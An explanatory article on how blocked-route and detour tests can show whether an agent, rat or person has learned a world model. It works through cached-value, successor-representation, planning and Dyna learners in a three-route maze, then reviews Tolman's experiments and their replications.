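# Behavioural tests for learned world models in AI agents

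## What a world model is, and four claims about one

A world model is information inside an agent about the layout of its environment and what actions do there. A behavioural test is meant to show, from the agent's behaviour alone, whether it has learned such a model. The simplest test is to block a route the agent usually takes. Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels from the lobby of an office building to the post room on the far side. Three corridors leave the lobby, and after some weeks of practice the robot always takes the east one. Then someone locks the door to the east corridor. The robot stops at the door, turns round, takes the north corridor and delivers the parcel.

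Several quite different mechanisms could have led the robot to arrive by a different corridor, but most people who watched it would say that it had a map of the building. The psychologist Edward Tolman drew a similar conclusion about rats in the 1940s, and researchers now draw it about neural networks. Whether the detour is good evidence for a map depends on what it means for the robot to have one, and people mean at least four things by this.

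### Agents, rewards and policies

The following terms come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error. An agent is a system that observes an environment and chooses actions in it, such as a robot or a rat in a maze. The state of the environment is its condition at a given moment, here the robot's position and which doors are open. The agent may observe only part of the state; for example, a camera in the lobby does not show the far end of a corridor. A reward is a number that scores what happens at each step. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward.

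A policy is the rule, usually learned, by which an agent turns what it has observed into an action. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes it as π(a | h, g), the probability of taking action a given the history h of the agent's observations and actions so far and its present task g. The robot needs the history because a fixed rule that used only the camera's current view would send it back to the east corridor every time it returned to the lobby. A rule that uses the history can respond to the locked door the robot met a minute ago. The definition doesn't specify how the agent gets from history to action. The agent may do a long calculation or look the answer up in a table, and the policy is the same if the actions are the same.

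The environment's transition function, P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability that taking action a in state s leads to state s′. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a world model as an approximation to this function whose error stays within some bound. Zhu's definition is much looser and includes any learned representation of an environment's structure, state or dynamics that supports understanding, prediction or decisions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, require only that a network represent the current state of the world, and leave the effects of actions to future work. That is not enough for finding detours, because a robot could represent its exact position in the building and still have no information about where the north corridor leads.

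### How good an action is, and where it leads

Suppose the robot earns 10 points for each delivery and loses 1 for every stretch of corridor it travels. If the east route has 4 stretches, the north route 7 and the west route 12, the three choices in the lobby are worth 6, 3 and −2. An agent that stores those values and nothing else about the corridors is a cached-value learner. It records how good each action has proved, but not where the action leads. A planner stores the links between places (for example, east from the lobby leads to the print room) and chooses an action by following them to the post room and adding up the points for each route.

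An observer could not tell the planner from the cached-value learner on an ordinary day, or on the morning the east corridor is locked. With east unavailable, the planner searches for another path and finds the north one. The cached-value learner picks the remaining option with the highest cached value, which is also north, with a value of 3.

Now suppose the east and north corridors meet at a fire door just short of the post room, and the fire door is locked instead. Both robots go east, find the door locked and return to the lobby. The planner's stored links connect the north corridor to the same door, so it goes west. The cached-value learner has just had a bad result for east, but its number for north is still 3, so it goes north to the same locked door. It will try the west corridor once enough failed trips have lowered the other numbers.

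The planner is a modern form of an old proposal. In 1943 the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism with a small-scale model of reality in its head could try out alternatives there before acting. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* follows the idea from Craik to the present. It includes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had abandoned the idea by the late 1980s and held that the world is its own best model. A robot built on Brooks's principle would keep looking and reacting, and would carry no plan of the building. Richens and colleagues think events have largely supported Brooks, because model-free agents (those whose designers gave them no model to plan with) now cope with a wide range of tasks. They add that such agents may be learning models anyway.

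### Four claims

Li and colleagues report heated conversations about world models in which it was unclear what people were arguing about. At least some of the confusion comes from running together four claims about an agent:

1. The agent acts as if it had a model.
2. Somebody who knows the agent's policy can compute a model from it.
3. Somebody who inspects the agent's internal activity can read a model there.
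4. The agent uses that model to choose its actions.

We can predict a thermostat very well by assuming that it wants a warm room and knows how to get one, but we can recover hardly any model of the room from its rule. It switches the heater on when the room falls below 20 degrees and off when the room is warm enough. The same rule would run the heater in a draughty barn and in a sealed flat, so it contains no information about how fast either of them warms up. At most, someone who assumes that the thermostat works can infer that heaters raise temperatures.

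Theorems about agents that behave "as if" they had beliefs and preferences leave the same gap. Representation theorems, such as the classic one by the statistician Leonard Savage, prove that an agent whose choices obey certain consistency axioms behaves as if it were maximising the expected value of some set of preferences, given some set of beliefs. Richens and colleagues object that one may be able to fit such beliefs and preferences even to a policy that picks actions at random, which an agent can follow without learning anything about the world. They also criticise the "good regulator" theorem of Roger Conant and Ross Ashby (1970), which people often cite as proof that whatever controls a system must contain a model of it. They read the theorem as showing only that, under strong assumptions, the controller's policy is deterministic. A policy that takes the same action in every state is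 also deterministic, and it needs no model of the system.

Richens and colleagues prove that if an agent is competent enough at tasks with several steps, its policy alone determines an approximation to the environment's transition function. Their method gives the policy either-or goals and infers the probabilities of different outcomes from its choices. The proof assumes nothing about the agent's internals, so it applies even to a robot controlled entirely by a table that lists an action for every history and task, provided the robot performs well enough. No single row of that table records where the north corridor leads. That information is spread across a vast number of rows, and someone outside the robot has to do the computation to extract it.

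By Richens and colleagues' definition, the table robot's policy contains a world model. Li and colleagues would probably say the robot doesn't have one. They describe a program that uses a lookup table of move sequences to predict every next position in tic-tac-toe correctly, and they find it unhelpful to call this a model of the game. The two papers disagree less than their wording suggests, because Richens and colleagues are writing about what a policy determines, while Li and colleagues are writing about what a network represents.

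The gap is narrower for a neural network (a program made of many simple units, whose connections training adjusts). Richens and colleagues point out that a network's policy is a function of its internal activity, so that activity must somehow encode whatever the policy encodes. This does not guarantee that the encoding can be read. Li and colleagues require that a simple function, such as a linear one, be enough to extract the model, because a sufficiently complicated function could build the model on its own, and the model would then be wrongly attributed to the network.

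A network can also hold readable information that it never uses. Li and colleagues construct a case in which the activity at the middle of a network has two parts. One part contains a world model, and the later stages take their input only from the other. Somebody could read the robot's position on the floor plan accurately from the unused part, then erase that part, and the robot would drive exactly as before. Li and colleagues think this could easily happen in practice, because a network's activity has so many dimensions that some linear function of it is likely to match some simple fact about the world, whether or not the later stages use that fact. Researchers who train probes, small classifiers that read facts from internal activity, therefore often also make causal edits, altering the activity to see whether the behaviour changes accordingly.

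Li and colleagues use the example of a robot vacuum cleaner to illustrate how a model is used. The network converts a camera image of the living room into a position on a simplified floor plan, and that position is enough to determine how the robot moves. A planner must also use stored information about what its movements would lead to.

The four claims are not ordered from weakest to strongest, although the examples may make them look that way. A robot could hold an accurate map and consult it at every turn, but plan routes so badly that it stayed stuck at the locked door. It would use a model without acting as if it had one. Richens and colleagues concede that when an agent has learned a model but plans badly with it, reading the agent's internals may find what their own method, which analyses the policy, misses.

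### Why it matters which claim is true

The building's manager may only want to know whether parcels will arrive during next month's repairs, which doesn't require examining the robot's internals. If the robot has coped with twenty closures of different sorts, the description "it acts as if it had a map" is a reasonable guide to how it will handle the next one. A model computed from the robot's policy would be more precise, and Richens and colleagues note that their method works even when the internals are private. But the method recovers an approximation of the actual building, and this may differ from whatever representation the robot acts on.

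Explaining why the robot turned north is harder. "Because its map showed a way round" is true only if the robot used a map. If it took the next-highest number on a list, the explanation is false, however well it fits the behaviour. Whether the robot used a map or a list also matters for prediction once conditions differ enough from those already tried, as with the fire door. Li and colleagues remark that the crucial question in these debates is often whether good performance will carry over to new conditions. *Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models* gives the same reason for wanting to know about internal models, asserting that agents with robust ones generalise better to unfamiliar data.

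World models also differ in what they model. Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues (2026), in *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems*, distinguish predicting what the agent will observe given any actions it might take, predicting what the agent will do given what it observes, and predicting the course that the two actually follow together. Their example is essentially a hidden coin that the agent can either toss again or leave alone, getting an unreliable glimpse of it after each action. A model that covers every possible sequence of actions needs infinitely many states, because more glimpses of an untouched coin can always bring the odds to a new value. If the agent never leaves the coin alone more than twice in a row, it meets only a finite number of these situations, and a finite model predicts its experience just as well. Similarly, a robot that has only ever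 gone east might predict every camera image on its daily trip but have no basis for predicting what it would see in the other corridors.

### Models that nobody asked for

Much current work instead uses "world model" to mean a system that engineers build to simulate an environment. The survey *World Models* (2026) gives the core meaning as an agent's internal predictive model and describes how the term has broadened to include Genie, which learned from unlabelled internet video to generate virtual worlds a user can act in. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), by the Physical Intelligence Team at Shanghai AI Laboratory, finds no consensus on what a world model fundamentally is. It cites a classification that groups together systems that generate images, systems that predict changes of state and systems that propose actions. Li and colleagues note that a network called a world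 model because it simulates an environment need not contain a world model in their sense.

A world model clearly exists in a purpose-built simulator, or in an agent whose designers gave it a model to plan with. It is harder to tell whether an agent has one when its training only rewarded good actions. Zhu observes that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a model of the world, and that acting well often requires capturing something of how the environment works. If this is interpreted loosely enough, every competent agent has a world model by definition, and there is nothing left to test. The four claims leave something to test because an agent can satisfy one of them and fail another.

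The robot's detour in the lobby raises two questions. The first is whether the detour justifies the particular claim someone wants to base on it. The second is whether people apply the same standard to every kind of system. Anyone who credits a rat with a map because it made a detour, but not a machine that made the same detour, needs a reason for treating them differently.

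## How the blocked-route test works

To run a blocked-route test, an experimenter trains an agent until it reliably takes one route to a goal, closes part of that route, lets the agent discover the closure, and records where it goes next. The choice of which part to close can affect whether the test distinguishes a planner from a cached-value learner. In the delivery robot's building, only closing the fire door, which two routes shared, distinguished them. The other stages can go wrong too. A small maze makes this easier to see, because we can calculate what each kind of learner will do at every stage.

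### The maze and the training

The maze follows the layout of one that Tolman and his colleague Honzik built for rats. Three routes lead from the start to the goal:

- The short route takes 4 steps: start, A, J, K, goal.
- The middle route takes 6 steps: start, B1, B2, B3, J, K, goal.
- The long route takes 10 steps and passes through nine places of its own, C1 to C9.

The short and middle routes meet at junction J and share the last stretch to the goal. The corridors are one-way. A run ends when the agent reaches the goal or a closed door, and the experimenter then carries it back to the start.

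The agent gets a reward of 1 for entering the goal and nothing anywhere else. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward by a discount factor γ for each step of delay, so later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a route of n steps is worth 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ at the start. The short route is worth 0.9³ = 0.729, the middle one 0.9⁵ = 0.590 and the long one 0.9⁹ = 0.387.

Training has to include all three routes, because an agent that has only taken the short one has no basis for choosing between the other two, whatever its mechanism. In *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017) simulated the test with several learners in a grid of 100 squares. They let each learner wander for 10,000 steps before adding a reward, then gave it only five runs from the start to the goal.

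By the end of training all the learners described below take the short route. They differ in what they have stored.

### What each learner has stored

Nour, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive maps and schizophrenia*, describe the cached-value learner's store as a look-up table. The best-known way of filling in such a table is Q-learning, which Chris Watkins proposed in 1989. After every step the agent revises one entry:

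Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the place the agent was in, a is the action it took, r is the reward it received and s′ is the place it reached. Q(s, a) is the stored value of taking a in s, and maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′) is the highest value stored for any action a′ in s′. The term in brackets is the difference between the agent's new estimate of Q(s, a) and the stored value. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that difference that the agent adds to the stored value. After enough runs, the three entries for the start settle at 0.729, 0.590 and 0.387. The agent uses s′ to revise an entry and then discards s′, so no entry records that A leads to J.

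A successor-representation learner (successor learner, for short) stores what lies ahead of each place. Its table has an entry M(s, s′) for every pair of places, giving the number of visits to s′ that the agent can expect after leaving from s, with each visit discounted by γ for every step it lies in the future. The goal is three steps from A, so M(A, goal) is 0.9³. A separate list holds R(s′), the reward at each place. The value of a place is then

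V(s) = Σₛ′ M(s, s′) R(s′)

where the sum runs over all the places s′ in the maze. (*Accounting for multiscale processing in adaptive real-world decision-making via the hippocampus*, a review, gives the formula in the same form.) At the start, the learner compares the values of the first places on the three routes. Only the goal has a reward, so V(A) is 0.729 × 1, V(B1) is 0.590 and V(C1) is 0.387, the same numbers as before. The learner builds its table by experience, much as Q-learning does. After a step from s to s′ it revises the whole row for s:

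M(s, x) ← M(s, x) + α [ 1(x = s) + γ M(s′, x) − M(s, x) ]

where x stands for each place in turn and 1(x = s) is 1 if x is s itself and 0 otherwise.

The planner stores single steps, as an estimate of the transition function P(s′ | s, a), along with the rewards R(s). It works out values when it needs them:

V(s) = R(s) + γ maxₐ Σₛ′ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

In words, a place is worth its own reward plus 0.9 times the value of wherever the best action leads, averaged over the possible outcomes if the result is uncertain. The formula is recursive because V appears on both sides, and in this maze the planner can solve it by working back from the goal. The goal is worth 1, K 0.9, J 0.81 and A 0.729.

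### Closing the shared stretch

Now the experimenter closes the door between J and K. On the next run, all three learners take the short route as usual, reach J, find the door closed, and go back to the start without a reward.

To learn as much as possible from this failure, the two learners without a planner's model each go back over the run they have just made, from the last step to the first, with a learning rate of 1. A single failure then corrects every entry along the way. The cached-value learner's number for the short route drops to zero, but its number for the middle route stays at 0.590 because the failed run did not pass through any of the B places. On its next run it takes the middle route and arrives at the same closed door.

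The successor learner does no better and also takes the middle route. Its entries M(J, goal) and M(A, goal) fall to zero, and V(A) falls with them. M(B1, goal) stays at 0.590 because the learner updates a row only when it leaves the place that row belongs to.

The planner changes only its record of where the door at J leads. When it next calculates values, J drops to zero, and so do A, B3, B2 and B1, because they led to the reward only through J. C1 is still worth 0.387, so the planner takes the long route, which it may not have used since early in training.

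One run later the difference has disappeared, because the other two learners have also failed on the middle route, corrected its entries in the same way, and switched to the long route. From then on all three reach the goal every time, so an experimenter who recorded only whether the agents eventually found the way round would give them the same score. This is why the first choice counts for much more than recovery. Russek and colleagues argue that the difference is categorical and unrelated to speed of learning. The planner can choose correctly at the start as soon as it knows about the door, whereas the others must first make runs from the start to the door. Some experiments now include this distinction in the score. In *Phasor Agents*, a small-scale study of agents made from coupled oscillators, Trappe (2026) lets an agent explore without reward and measures whether it succeeds when a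 reward first appears.

The test should score the first *new* route the agent tries. If the learning rate were 0.5 instead of 1, the cached-value learner's value for the short route would fall only to 0.638 after one failure. This is still above 0.590, so the learner would return to the closed door once more before trying the middle route. That retry reflects how quickly the agent learns. A planner might also retry the door to check whether its record of it was right.

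If the experimenter closes the door between A and J instead, only the short route is lost. The cached-value learner has a value of zero for the short route and 0.590 for the middle one, so it takes the middle route. The successor learner does the same. The planner calculates that A is worth zero and B1 is still worth 0.590, so it also takes the middle route. All three reach the goal on their first attempt at a detour, so the experimenter learns nothing from the detour about what they have stored.

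This is a problem for a claim in *Linear reinforcement learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*, which presents a model of efficient planning. The paper argues that an agent must be planning if it adapts to changes of this kind without extensive retraining, and that its failures may reveal where it saves computation by reusing old quantities. The successor learner's failures fit this account very well. Whether success shows planning depends on where the block is, since an agent that merely falls back on its second-best number can be right by luck.

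### Letting the agent find out

In the version above, the agent met the closed door on an ordinary run, which was enough to correct its values along the whole short route, so the test was informative only because of the shared stretch. Russek and colleagues used a stricter procedure that does not need a shared stretch. After training, they put up a wall, placed the agent in the square beside it, let it take a single step, and repeated this 40 times. The agent learned about the wall thoroughly without walking to it from the start. They then checked which way the agent would go based on its values.

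In the three-route maze, this would mean placing the agent at J and letting it try the door. The cached-value learner updates its value for J, and the successor learner updates its row for J. Neither update changes what the learner uses to choose a route at the start, so both set off down the short route even though they have just found the door closed 40 times. The planner takes the long route. With this procedure, even a block between A and J distinguishes the cached-value learner from the planner, because the cached-value learner still values the short route at 0.729 after the planner has switched to the middle one.

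Russek and colleagues ran each learner 500 times on each task and also varied its settings, such as its learning rate. No settings let a learner pass a task it had failed in their main results, but some settings made a learner fail a task it had passed. A pass in this version of the test is therefore more informative than a failure.

They also criticise a conditioning procedure that researchers often present as equivalent to a detour. An animal learns to press a lever for food, and the experimenter then starts giving it food whether it presses or not. The animal discovers that pressing no longer makes a difference while it is pressing and eating as usual. A cached-value learner would relearn the value of pressing from this experience, so the procedure can't show that the animal has a model.

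### Changing the reward instead

Suppose that all the doors are open and the experimenter moves the reward from the goal to C3, the third place on the long route. This is a reward change, because the corridors still lead to the same places and only the rewards at the goal and C3 have changed. The experimenter places the agent at the goal and then at C3, so that it learns that the goal no longer has the reward and C3 does, without making a run from the start.

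The successor learner changes two items in its list of rewards, R(goal) to 0 and R(C3) to 1. Its table M stays the same because each place still leads to the same places. Multiplying out gives V(A) = 0, V(B1) = 0 and V(C1) = 0.9² = 0.81, so the learner takes the long route on its first run. The planner computes the same values. The cached-value learner still has a value of 0.729 for the short route, so it goes to the empty goal.

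Closing a door is a transition change, which alters where an action leads. It makes some entries of M wrong, and the successor learner has no quick way to find out which. The entry M(B1, goal) summarises five steps of travel in a single number, without recording that the fourth step goes from J to K. When that step becomes impossible, the learner has to travel the middle route to discover that the number is out of date.

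The whole table contains the missing information, but in a form that this learner never uses. Russek and colleagues give the relation M = (I − γT)⁻¹, where I is the identity matrix and T is the table of single steps that the agent takes under its past policy. Given an accurate copy of M, one can solve for T = (I − M⁻¹)/γ and find that B3 leads to J and J leads to K. The successor learner fails the test even though its memory is enough to compute a model of the maze's links, so its failure is good evidence about how it chooses but not about what it has stored.

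The following table gives the first new choice in each version so far, assuming the generous correction after a failed run.

| Change, and how the agent learns of it | Cached-value learner | Successor learner | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared stretch closed; agent meets the door on a run | middle | middle | long |
| Short route's own stretch closed; agent meets the door on a run | middle | middle | middle |
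| Shared stretch closed; agent set down beside the door | short again | short again | long |
| Reward moved to C3; agent set down at both places | short again | long | long |

The successor learner can fail to adapt to new rewards when a maze has decisions after the start, because its table, M, predicts visits under the agent's past policy. The three-route maze doesn't reveal this because its only decision is at the start. Russek and colleagues built a maze with later decisions. They trained the learners to go to a reward of 10 from two starting places, then put a reward of 20 in a corner that the learners had learned to turn away from. The table predicted almost no visits to that corner, so from one of the starting places the learner still headed for the smaller reward. A more elaborate successor learner, which passes the blocked-route test by rebuilding its table from stored single steps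 before each choice, also fails this test.

### Dyna, which rehearses what it has stored

The two learners above rehearsed a little when they went back over a failed run. The Dyna systems that Richard Sutton developed around 1990 rehearse much more. A Dyna agent chooses its actions by looking up cached values, but it also records where each action led. Between real steps, it picks recorded transitions and applies its usual update to each as if it had just happened. Sutton calls this record a world model in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*. The record also meets the definition used here, although the agent uses it to choose actions only indirectly, by correcting its cached values beforehand.

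If a Dyna agent based on Q-learning fails at J in the three-route maze and overwrites its record of where the door leads, it must still rehearse four transitions, in this order, to lower its value for the middle route: B3 to J, B2 to B3, B1 to B2, start to B1. Each rehearsal carries the zero back one place. The maze has 18 transitions, so an agent that picks them at random, with a learning rate of 1, needs 72 rehearsals on average before it will avoid the middle route. If the experimenter allows several hundred rehearsals, the agent nearly always takes the long route next and looks like a planner, but with only ten it almost certainly takes the middle route and looks like a cached-value learner.

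Russek and colleagues likewise found in their simulations that Dyna passed every test they set when it had enough rehearsal and failed them all, including the reward changes, when it had too little. They suggest varying the length of the rest between tasks, or giving the subject a distracting task during it. A planner that works out its route at the moment of choice doesn't need the rest, so a detour that appears only after a rest would point to rehearsal.

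Sutton's own blocking experiment instead measured how long agents took to discover that a path had closed and find a new one. For the first 1,000 time steps a short path led to the goal, and then he closed it and opened a longer one. He compared three Dyna systems, all with ten rehearsals for every real step, and averaged the results over 50 runs. The two that used Q-learning reliably found the new path after about 800 more steps. They could not have planned an immediate detour, because the new path had only just opened and no model learned beforehand could have included it. The third system, Dyna-AHC, stored its policy separately from its values and received almost no reward in the 2,000 steps after the change. It too had a learned world model and rehearsed with it just as often, so its failure was not evidence that it lacked a model.

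### Shortcuts, hidden blocks and hidden goals

Many agents find it harder to adapt when a path opens than when one closes. In Sutton's shortcut experiment, the three systems learned a long path for 3,000 steps, and then he opened a shorter one. The long path still worked, so an agent that kept using it had no occasion to find the new opening. Only Dyna-Q+ found the shortcut, because it added a bonus to each action's value that grew with the square root of the time since it last tried that action. This constant checking slightly lowered its rate of reward while the maze stayed the same. The other Q-learning system had the same kind of model but no bonus, and it missed the shortcut. A shortcut test run this way therefore measures how much an agent explores.

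To test for a model, the experimenter has to make sure the agent knows about the shortcut before scoring its choice. Russek and colleagues think experiments in which animals come across a shortcut on their usual path are a somewhat cleaner test of the successor learner than typical detour experiments. But they warn that it is often hard to tell what role exploration played, or whether the animals were simply steering by what they could see.

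What the agent sees can also confound a detour test. If it could see from the starting point that the door at J was closed and that two of the corridors led there, it could choose the third without remembering anything about the maze. Hiding the door rules out this explanation for success, but then the agent has to find the door itself, and a run that ends at the closed door also gives it a chance to relearn. Placing the agent beside the hidden door avoids both problems.

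In *When Remembering and Planning Are Worth It*, Madani, Burns and colleagues (2026) hide the barriers by letting their simulated agent sense only the four squares next to it. Each day it sets out from home to find food, and overnight some of the barriers move. In some experiments the food moves too. An agent with a map plans a path from memory and replans when it hits an unexpected barrier. The comparison agent has no map. It uses a sense like smell to choose moves that bring it closer to the food, and it makes some random moves because a purely greedy agent gets stuck in dead ends. In the harder mazes, the map-based agents needed as little as a twentieth of the steps, as long as the barriers did not move too often and the agent did not lose track of its position too badly. This is good evidence that a map is worth having, but it is less useful for deciding whether an unfamiliar agent has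 one. The number of steps to food combines the effects of searching, remembering and luck over a whole day, and no single choice in that total distinguishes the planner from the successor learner.

### Controls

*Accounting for multiscale processing in adaptive real-world decision-making via the hippocampus* argues that current experiments sometimes fail to establish how far an agent relies on a model. The simplest safeguard is to put agents of known design through the same test. A positive control, built to plan with a model, should pass, and a negative control, built without one, should fail. Both need the same maze, training and exposure to the block as the agent under study. If the negative control passes, an agent can solve the maze without a model, as with the door between A and J. If the positive control fails, the test is too hard or leaves too little time, so another agent's failure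 is little evidence that it lacks a model.

A negative control should also be as capable as its design allows. Russek and colleagues chose one that was stronger than a plain cached-value learner because it looked one step ahead before consulting its cached values, and it still failed both the reward change and the detour. In studies of rats and people, nobody can supply a control animal with a known mechanism, but simulated agents can run the same maze. *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* compares the paths of rats and humans with those of simulated successor learners and planners in a maze where the obstructions on the way to a hidden goal changed frequently.

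Some agents will choose the long route for reasons that have nothing to do with the door. An agent that has given up on the short route and picks between the other two at random will be right half the time, so a single correct choice is weak evidence. The chance that ten such agents all choose correctly is 1 in 1,024. Repeating the test does not rule out a fixed habit, such as always switching to the corridor farthest from the one that failed. If the long route is the farthest, an agent with that habit passes every time.

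The version of the test that could not distinguish the agents on its own is useful here. When the door between A and J is closed, the agent with the fixed habit still takes the long route, while a planner takes the middle one. A planner should take the middle route when only the short one is closed, and the long route when the closed door is on the shared stretch. An experimenter can check for this combination by running both versions, on separate groups of agents or with enough open-door runs in between.

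*Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* combines the two in a simulation. Before the day of the test, forty simulated animals ran Tolman and Honzik's maze 12 times with every path open and then 156 times with the shortest path blocked. This gave them long practice choosing between the two remaining paths. If an animal keeps to the middle path throughout this practice and switches to the long one only when the block moves to the shared stretch, a standing preference for the long path cannot explain the switch.

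## What blocked routes showed about rats and people

Tolman and Honzik put rats through the three-path maze in 1930. The rats came to prefer the short path, and when a block closed only that path, they mostly switched to the middle one. Then the experimenters moved the block to the stretch that the short and middle paths share. Most of the rats ran up to it, backed out and took the long path without trying the middle one first, which Tolman and Honzik called insight. Of the three learners compared earlier, only the planner does this.

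If that result is sound, rats are a good precedent for inferring a map from a detour. But *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) mentions a later critique of the experiment's methods. The case for maps in animals has never depended on that experiment alone. Two of Tolman's other experiments are at least as famous, though one of them has replicated poorly.

### Learning a maze before there is food in it

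In the same year, Tolman and Honzik published an experiment on latent learning, which means learning a maze before it contains any reward. Once a day, their rats ran a maze with many blind alleys. One group found food at the end every time, another never did, and a third found none until day 11. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook figure based on their data, shows that on day 12, after finding food only once, the third group ran the maze as well as the rats that had been fed there every day.

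Putting food in the maze changes the reward, and a successor learner can handle that as well as a planner can, so the result doesn't distinguish between them.

It is less clear whether the result rules out a cached-value learner. A learner that went back over its whole run after finding the food would give every correct turn a higher value than the blind alley beside it, and would run well the next day. But then the rats that got food from the start should also have run well on day 2, and they improved only gradually.

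A better defence of the cached-value account is that being taken out of the maze at the end of each run may have been a mild reward for the unfed rats. They could then have learned the right turns in the first ten days but had little reason to use them until food appeared. *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, a review of 48 introductory psychology textbooks, calls it a persistent error to say that these experiments prove that learning needs no reinforcement.

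### The sunburst maze

In 1946 Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish trained 56 female rats to cross a platform and follow a long raised runway, with several right-angled turns, to a box of food. A desk lamp behind the food was the only light in the room. After each rat had made five full runs, the experimenters removed the food box, blocked the old runway just beyond the platform and added 18 straight paths that fanned out from the platform. Path 6 led almost exactly to where the food had been.

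A rat's choice counted when it reached the end of a path, 1.83 metres away. Three rats never reached the end of one. Of the other 53 rats, 19 (36 per cent) chose path 6. Path 1, at the edge of the fan, came second with 9. The experimenters left out the six leftmost paths, which were shorter than the rest, so random choice among the remaining 12 would have put four or five rats on each.

Tolman and his colleagues concluded that the rats had learned where the food was, expected to find it there and inferred which new path led to it. In a 1948 article, *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men*, Tolman described what they had learned as a "wider comprehensive map". *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps* points out that in the 1946 paper he and his colleagues never used the term "cognitive map" and called their view an expectancy theory. Philosophers and psychologists often treat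 the 1948 article as the point where Tolman gave up behaviourism, but Delmore (2025) argues in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps* that they are reading later psychology into the article. Either way, Tolman was making the fourth claim set out earlier, that the rats used a map to choose, based on where 53 rats ended up.

The rats were also slow, taking three and a half minutes on average and never less than 85 seconds. All of them tried the blocked runway first, and each went a little way down at least two other paths before choosing one. These choices hardly qualify if a test should score the first new route an agent tries. When a rat chose one of the six short paths, the experimenters let it choose again and counted its second choice.

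### Eighty years of replications

Duvelle and Grieves collected the published sunburst studies of rats, squirrel monkeys and people. They found 13, including the original, with 47 experiments in total. The subjects preferred the shortcut in 17 per cent of the experiments, or about eight. In 32 per cent they preferred a path right next to the blocked runway, and in 26 per cent they had no preference. In the rest they favoured an outermost path, a path towards or away from a light, or a path with nothing special about it. Duvelle and Grieves counted a tie between the shortcut and another kind of path as a preference for the shortcut, so the 17 per cent is more likely to be too high than too low. None of the six studies published in the 20 years after the original reproduced its result.

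The best-known objection to Tolman's original experiment is that the rats may simply have walked towards the lamp, but the behaviour of rats in other experiments makes this unlikely. In two close copies of the experiment, the experimenters moved the lamp before the test, and the rats took paths towards it no more often than chance. In a circular version, one path led straight to both the light and the place where the food had been, but most of the rats took paths beside the old runway, which led the opposite way. The only subjects who reliably followed the light were people in virtual mazes. Tolman never separated the lamp from the food, so the objection can't be ruled out for his own rats.

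Subjects that chose a path next to the blocked one seem to have been repeating the response they had learned in training as closely as the new maze allowed. The psychologist David Olton thought that an animal might instead be trying to rejoin the familiar route beyond the block, which would be a good use of a map. Duvelle and Grieves could check this because, in most of the mazes, one of the two neighbouring paths was more likely to cross the old runway further on. Across the experiments, the subjects did not prefer that path.

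Nobody has explained why Tolman's rats did so much better. They came from unusual strains, bred for good or bad performance in another maze, but both kinds took the shortcut about equally often. Two later teams followed the original training schedule exactly and still saw no shortcutting.

A rat's failure in this maze is poor evidence that it has no map. In one of the virtual versions, the experimenters afterwards stood people at the choice point and asked them to point to the goal. The group that had taken the shortcut most often pointed no better than the others. People also drew reasonably accurate plans of the maze whether or not they had chosen the right path. They are the closest thing here to a positive control, because they can show that they know where the goal is, and many of them still fail.

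Part of the trouble is that the test maze has to be new. A rat that already knows the shortcut can take it without inferring anything, but a rat in an unfamiliar place may explore or freeze instead of looking for food. In one replication, 53 per cent of the rats never chose a path.

### Shortcuts that are really new

The biologist Andrew Bennett reviewed the evidence for cognitive maps in 1996 and argued that most of the reported shortcuts had simpler explanations. The animal might have travelled the route before. It might have recognised familiar landmarks from a new angle and headed for them. Or it might have used path integration, keeping a running total of its own turns and distances so that it knew the straight-line direction to one important place. Bennett thought the concept of a cognitive map was no longer useful.

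Experiments on honeybees support his point. In an influential experiment, bees seemed to fly novel shortcuts between two feeding sites, but several later teams could reproduce this only when prominent landmarks at one site were visible from the other. Path integration might also account for one of the few successful sunburst replications, in which four blind rats preferred the shortcut. It fits Tolman's own result less well, because errors in path integration should spread an animal's choices over the paths on either side of the correct one, and Tolman's rats chose those paths less often than chance.

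Grieves, who co-wrote the sunburst review, had tested this directly with Paul Dudchenko in 2013. Their rats failed to take a novel shortcut, though they could take one they had already experienced.

This counts against Tolman's comprehensive map, but not against every world model. The planner in the three-route maze got round the closed door by recombining links it had already travelled. It could not infer that a new path across the middle of the maze led to the goal, because that requires information about distances and directions. A rat could have the same limitation, in which case it would fail the sunburst test and pass Tolman and Honzik's, but still have a model of which places lead to which. The two experiments usually appear together as evidence for the same thing, although the sunburst maze is considerably more demanding.

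### Rats and people in the same maze

A more recent approach compares an animal's behaviour with that of several known learners to see which it most resembles. William de Cothi and colleagues, including Duvelle and Grieves, took this approach with nine rats and 18 people in *Predictive maps in rats and humans for spatial navigation* (2022).

The rats' maze was a two-metre square of 100 raised tiles, and the experimenters removed tiles to leave gaps that the rats could not cross. One tile, which looked like all the others, delivered chocolate milk if the rat waited on it for five seconds. The experimenters rubbed chocolate milk into the other tiles too, so that the rats could not find the goal by smell. The only landmark was a black sheet on one side. The people wore virtual-reality headsets and moved through a copy of the maze at the speed of a rat, looking for a hidden gold star that was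 worth money. A virtual fog hid everything on the floor beyond the neighbouring tiles. After training on the complete floor, rats and people went through the same 25 layouts, with ten runs of up to 45 seconds in each.

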